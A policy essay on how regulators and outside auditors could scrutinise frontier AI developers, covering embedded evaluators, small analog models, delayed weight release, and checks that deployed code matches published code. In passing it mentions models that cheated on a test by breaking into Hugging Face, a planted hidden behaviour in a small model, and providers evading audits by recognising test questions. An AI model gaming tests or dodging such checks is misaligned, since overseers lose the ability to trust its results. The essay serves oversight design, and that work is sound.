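Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo, a testing organisation that is moving into embedded evaluation, has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound, because testing a released model cannot show how a company supervises its unreleased ones.

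In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shares some information with evaluators but will not publish it. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. METR publishes its own conclusions.

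METR published its first reports under this arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a good deal of other unpublished data. Outside scrutiny should produce this kind of disagreement, and METR's review did so without anyone publishing the code.

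Readers could not check much of the reasoning in the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers most need to see evidence for themselves when it can be interpreted in different ways.

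Two critics quoted by Krywko expect deeper problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warns that auditors who are given a desk and invited to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A law could limit this loss of independence by having the regulator choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and replace them every year or two.

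A voluntary arrangement also lets each company decide how much to show. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

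Illinois now requires audits under SB 315, but legislators in other states removed similar clauses from SB 53 and the RAISE Act before those bills became law. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress must require independent monitors for all companies. To replace a publication requirement, such a law would need to give auditors the right to read the training code and the instructions that determine rewards. It should also let them publish unfavourable findings and have the regulator, not the company, decide disputed redactions.

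### Publishing a small related model

Outside researchers can do more with weights than with test reports, but the weights of a frontier model are the most dangerous part to publish. As a compromise, *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each developer publish the weights of an "analog model", a small relative of its frontier model. The developer would train the analog model on the same data and with the same objectives as the frontier model, then refine it using the frontier model's answers.

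The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the frontier model, and the developer would release it one to three months later. It would come with a general description of the data and the scripts used to make it, under a licence that allowed broad use. Researchers would look for faults in the analog and develop fixes, which the developer could apply to the frontier model.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate the cost for an analog with 8 billion weights:

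| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Refining on the large model's answers | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting the files for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

This estimate is far too low if the analog has to learn from the same data. The general assistant used earlier to illustrate H.R. 8094 had 300 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of training text. An analog with 8 billion weights would be 2.7% of its size. Training it on all that text would take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.9 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 1.3 million chip-hours, more than 200 times the estimate. It would cost about $16 million at the hourly price Upadhyay and colleagues use, or $2.7 million at $2 an hour. Sharing data and software with the main training run, as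 they suggest, would save staff time but would not reduce the number of operations. A frontier developer could still easily afford the analog, so the error weakens the estimate more than the proposal.

The scientific evidence is a bigger problem, because it comes mostly from small models. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in a model with half a billion weights and found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and the bad behaviour fell from nearly 100% of triggered cases to under 5%. In another experiment, adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights worked in a model with 8 billion. The larger models in these experiments were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas under the proposed limits a frontier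 model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog.

Their main example involving a frontier model does not fill the gap. They write that GPT-4, trained on the answers of a small GPT-2 model, recovered over 90% of its performance on standard alignment tests. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, reported a more modest result. The resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

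The malicious answers described earlier are better support, because researchers produced them both in GPT-4o and in a model with half a billion weights. Some faults evidently appear in models of very different sizes, but others probably need a capable model. A small analog might have the same tendency to cheat on a test as the models that broke into Hugging Face but lack the skill to do it, so researchers might never notice the tendency. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for more research on it.

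The size limit also needs a fixed ceiling alongside the percentage. For a frontier model with 3 trillion weights, 5% is 150 billion, which is more than the larger version of gpt-oss has. An analog that size could be dangerous in itself, and it could compete with commercial products. The developer would also have an incentive to make the analog better behaved than the model it represents, so a regulator would have to compare the two.

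The proposal also misdescribes drug law. It cites the Hatch-Waxman Act as requiring companies to disclose chemical formulations and trial results so that others can make generics. The Act does not give generic companies the original recipe, and the duty to post trial results comes from other legislation. Nothing in drug law resembles publishing a weaker version of the product, so a drafter should defend analog models on their scientific value. The proposed enforcement power is just as doubtful. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest using the American export-control statute, but it exists to restrict transfers of technology, not to compel them, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

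### Publishing after a delay

A law could instead let developers keep a model closed while it earns most of its income, then require them to publish it. There is a voluntary precedent in xAI's August 2025 release of the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of 2024.

How quickly a model loses its commercial value depends on how soon cheaper models match its performance. Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year at a steady rate, so that after *t* months it is the original cost divided by 13^(*t*/12). If a task costs $1 with the best model on the day that model is released, another model can do it equally well for about 28 cents six months later, 8 cents after twelve months, and 0.6 cents after twenty-four.

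At that rate, a competitor that received the weights after a year would get a model that is expensive for what it does. Customers would have little reason to buy it, so the original developer would lose few sales. The commercial argument against publication would weaken quite quickly, at least for weights.

The result depends on how fast costs are assumed to fall. If they fell only threefold a year, the same task would still cost about 33 cents after twelve months, and the old model would stay competitive for longer. The calculation also covers only the cost of using models. The value of training code may fall more slowly, because a developer can use the same methods in its next model.

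A model's danger and its commercial value can fall at different rates. A year-old model that can help someone design a virus may be nearly worthless as a product, but the virus would be just as deadly, and a vaccine could still be years away. The danger could even grow as costs fall, because more people could afford to run the model. But if a model's only dangerous skill is finding one kind of software flaw, the danger mostly disappears once everyone has repaired that flaw, even if the model goes on earning money for years.

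A cheaper model with the same general score also does not show that the dangerous skill is already public. Every model that has the skill might be closed, with filters that block requests to use it. In that case, the first one to have its weights published would be the first that anyone could use without those filters, even if the model was old.

A sensible law would therefore treat the two questions separately. It could base the minimum delay, perhaps a year for weights, on how fast a model's income falls. When the delay ended, independent testers would check whether the weights would give people a dangerous ability they could not already get. If so, the developer would keep the weights private, and the testers would repeat the check every six months. Training code would need a longer delay, or an exemption for methods still in use.

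The main drawback of waiting is that scrutiny would come too late for most users. By then the company would probably have replaced the model, although its successors might share some of its faults. Late access would still help scientists who want to repeat earlier work and people suing over harm the old model caused, but the law would have to make developers preserve each version they deployed.

### Comparing the options

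A legislature can combine these rules. For example, auditors could confirm that a company had reported every test it registered, and a delayed release would eventually let everyone check the auditors' conclusions. The ratings below are judgements, and they include immediate publication of weights and training code for comparison.

| Rule | Scrutiny | Safety | Competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
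| Publish weights and training code at release | Greatest, and open to everyone | Highest danger for the most capable models | Rivals get the model and the methods | High |
| Publish test evidence | Good for dangers that someone tests for | Little danger if hazardous details stay out | Little effect | Low |
| Show the code to a regulator | Deep, but the public sees only conclusions | Little danger if the code stays on the developer's machines | Methods stay secret | Low, if the law limits use and protects secrecy |
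| Admit auditors | Deep, with partly public findings | Little danger, though more people could leak | Methods stay secret; audits cost relatively more for small developers | Low to moderate, mostly over redactions |
| Publish a small related model | Useful for research, uncertain for faults that need a capable model | Low danger with a firm size limit | Some help to start-ups and researchers | Moderate, since the developer still gives up weights |
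| Publish after a delay | Full, but late | Depends on whether defences have caught up | Much less loss than immediate publication | Moderate for weights, higher for methods still in use |

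## Checking that the published code is the code in use

A company could publish one version of its program and run another. It might do this deliberately, for example to hide its use of a cheaper model at busy times, or by accident, because developers update their software so often that a published copy can be out of date within days. New York's DNA lab altered its program soon after introducing it, and defence experts took about five years to find the change.

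### How Volkswagen's cars passed their tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. American regulators measured emissions by running a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the company's engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

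In 2014 the engineers made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the steering wheel's angle. They installed the change in existing cars through an update that the company told regulators would fix durability and emissions problems.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in March 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. For about 18 months afterward, Volkswagen employees told regulators that it had innocent technical causes. EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015 (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*), and a week later it announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

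A duty to publish source code might not have stopped Volkswagen's cheating, because a company willing to lie about an update could also have published a clean copy of the program. A test of its cars in ordinary use exposed the cheating. An AI company could cheat in a similar way by recognising an auditor's account or a standard set of test questions and sending those requests to a better model.

### How regulators check drugs

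Drug regulators make the equivalent check by inspecting factories. Under the FDA's manufacturing rules, a company must test every batch for the identity and strength of its active ingredient before selling it, record how it made the batch, and keep samples until at least a year after the expiry date. Inspectors can enter the factory, read the records and take samples, and in the United States they usually arrive unannounced.

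But records can be false. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and lying to the FDA, in a settlement worth $500 million. A former employee had reported the company.

Model weights are easier to check than pills in one respect, because a copy of the file can be compared with the original for an exact match. But a chatbot's customers receive only its answers, so they can't make this comparison. Several technical checks can partly make up for this.

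### Fingerprints and reproducible builds

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one weight out of 300 billion produces a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to make two different files with the same hash. The law should let the regulator replace the formula, in case the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect it.

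A developer can publish a hash of its weights and keep the weights secret. An inspector who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the developer has not swapped the file. Hashes are useful under the narrower rules too, because auditors can use them to show that the model they tested is the one the company registered. But a hash does not show which file the company's servers are running.

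Servers run a program that a tool called a compiler has translated from source code into machine instructions. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time or the name of a folder. In a reproducible build, the developer removes these differences and specifies the exact tools, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash. The makers of Tor Browser, a privacy tool, already do this. A match proves that the program came from the published source, but not that the source is safe or that the servers run that program.

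Nobody can check training code this way. Repeating a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the prices used earlier, and the new weights would still differ from the old ones. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips may add their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues.

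An auditor could still check a sample of the training run. Suppose the developer saves the model at 1,000 evenly spaced points during training and registers a hash of each copy. The auditor picks 50 of the stretches between saves at random, reruns them with the published code and data, and checks that the results are close. If the developer had secretly used different code in 20 of the stretches, the auditor would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. The check would cost about 5% as much as the original training, or $7 million. No frontier developer appears to have had such a check, so a law requiring developers to publish training code would depend on the least proven method.

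### Attestation and proofs

Hardware attestation links a published hash to a running server. It works in four steps:

1. The chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each program before running it.
3. The hardware signs the list of hashes with its key.
4. The user's device checks the signature, compares the list with the published hashes, and sends its request only if they match.

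A valid attestation proves that genuine hardware started the listed software. It covers the weights or the system prompt only if their hashes are on the list. The user still has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. The listed software may also have faults.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent failures at small companies that sell attested AI services. Phala had left a server in a developers' mode that bypassed the protection. In November, an attacker exploited a flaw in software running inside a protected machine at NEAR AI. Volunteers had reviewed that software and noted in August that some of its controls required no password, but they missed the steps the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these companies rely on.

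In November, Anthropic released a prototype that does not depend on trusting a chip. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the provider publishes a hash of its weights and attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic tried the method on a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Checking a proof took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing it took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model.

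Proving every reply this way would be far too expensive, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. If 1% of replies came from a different model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The developer would have to store each request and reply before learning which ones the regulator had chosen, which would conflict with promises to delete users' conversations. The proof also covers only the model, so the developer could still change the filters around it.

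### Comparing answers

If the weights are public, outsiders can test a service without the provider's cooperation. They run the published model on their own machines, put the same questions to it and to the service, and check whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. A single answer proves little, because a model's replies to the same question vary.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes one way to check whether a service is running the published model. In a simplified version, the tester gets 99 answers to a question from a trusted copy of that model and one from the service, then ranks all 100 by a numerical score, such as how probable the trusted copy finds each answer. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the service's answers to many questions cluster near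 one end of the ranking, it is probably running a different model.

Honest services also differ, since each chooses how much randomness to allow and which default instructions to add. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test meant to allow for these differences, using 143,955 responses and 26 honest services that ran one of two open-weight models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service no more than 6.9% of the time. When a service used a different model for a tenth of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

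These error rates are low enough to justify an inspection but not a fine. A regulator that tested 26 honest services every month could expect up to 1.8 false accusations each month. A dishonest provider could evade the tests by recognising the test questions or by mixing answers from the real model with answers from a substitute, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. Testers should use ordinary questions and ordinary paid accounts to make the tests harder to recognise. For a closed model, only someone with access to the weights could make the comparison, although outsiders could still detect changes in a service's answers over time.

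### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The most developed system of this kind in wide use is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to record the hash of all code running on these servers in a public log, from which it cannot remove entries without detection. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software whose hash is in the log can read it. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it.

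Apple gives researchers the compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code, and publishes the source for only some of the components that matter most to security. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, also describes tools for running the server software on a Mac with demonstration models, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. The system is meant to prove that Apple cannot see or keep users' data, but it does not show outsiders how Apple trained its models or whether their answers are safe.

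An outside researcher, Drinor Selmanaj of the security company Sentry, used this access to find a flaw in the program that sets up each server. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Sentry, 2026) explains that someone able to supply a server's configuration could have written files to the server and redirected data about its operation. Selmanaj used Apple's research tools, and in the published source a function meant to check the configuration was empty. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. This is good evidence for publication, because attestation alone would have confirmed only that the server was running the approved software, which contained the flaw.

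*PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, raised the more basic objection that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys and so vouches for itself. Apple has since partly answered this objection. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most sensitive components there must pass checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

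Apple also writes the software on the user's phone, and that software can block connections to an unlisted server. Someone using a chatbot in a web browser has no such safeguard, so a law might need inspectors or independent apps to check the server.

No frontier developer appears to have matched PCC for its main chatbot. Google's Private AI Compute came closest in purpose, but its first release relied on an outside review, and Google promised more attestation later. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere announced plans in September 2026 to publish all the software that serves models in its Model Vault product, so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't leak data. Miller notes that OpenAI began testing a private service in November. Developers have their own reason to continue, because the same hardware can keep weights encrypted and so make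 them harder to steal, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out.

### What counts as a new version

A useful rule for updates, drawn from PCC, is to log the hash before the software runs and publish the software later. The law could define a new version as any change to the hash of a covered part, so that a developer couldn't call a change too small to count. The definition must include settings that a program fetches while it runs, or a developer could change its product remotely without altering any logged file.

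Not every new version needs the same treatment. The FDA requires approval before a company makes a major change to a drug's manufacture, advance notice of many moderate changes, and only an annual report of minor ones. A similar scheme for AI might look like this, with deadlines that are suggestions:

| Change | Publication deadline | Additional duty |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Same day | Keep every earlier version available, with its dates |
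| Ordinary change to covered code | 30 days | Describe any effect on users |
| Security repair | 90 days, or when every server has the repair, if sooner | Tell the regulator at once, in confidence |
| New or retrained weights | Test evidence on release; the weights themselves only if and when the law requires | Repeat the main safety tests |

Companies often run several versions at once to compare them. The log should therefore give the dates each version was in use and its share of requests, so that a company could not publish only a version that served 1% of users.

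### Inspection and penalties

The regulator's inspectors should be able to arrive unannounced, choose servers at random, take hashes from them and compare the hashes with the log. The breath-test case showed that inspectors also need the right to question engineers. Outside researchers can supplement these visits by testing the service as customers, if the law protects their accounts.

The security firm NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review one Google privacy system. Reviewing five frontier developers four times a year at that rate would take 2,000 person-days a year, the work of about nine full-time specialists. The real figure would probably be higher, because NCC Group examined only one of the systems a developer runs.

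Late publication should bring a modest daily fine that starts automatically, to avoid repeating the FDA's long failure to fine anyone for overdue trial results. Deception needs a much larger penalty because the company may expect not to be caught. If secretly using a cheaper model saves $50 million and the chance of getting caught is one in four, a fine below $200 million leaves the company better off on average.

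Volkswagen's penalties and settlements in the United States came to about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car, although much of this went to buying back cars and repairing environmental damage. The company also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees, and one of them, Oliver Schmidt, was later sentenced to seven years in prison. An AI law could create similar personal responsibility by requiring a named executive to certify that the log is complete.

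### Signs of a failing rule

A regulator can use the log to check whether the published code is out of date. If 80% of a developer's requests go to versions whose code is overdue for publication, the public repository doesn't show the code that handles most requests. X's recommendation code had no such log, so readers could not tell how closely it matched the live system.

Missing components are also easy to test for. The regulator can give an outside team only the published material and ask it to build the program. If the team cannot produce a file with the registered hash, something is missing or wrong.

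Judging whether a redaction is justified takes more judgement than checking that the published code matches the code in use. The European Medicines Agency published its first trial reports with almost no commercial redactions, so the regulator should immediately review any developer that blacks out a third of its code. It should also publish the share of material each company redacted and how often it rejected the company's reasons.

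If nobody reports faults, the code may be good, or nobody may be reading it. A regulator could find out by paying researchers to examine a sample, and by offering rewards for finding faults, as Apple does. If they find serious faults in code that had been public for months, the rule is getting code published but not scrutinized.
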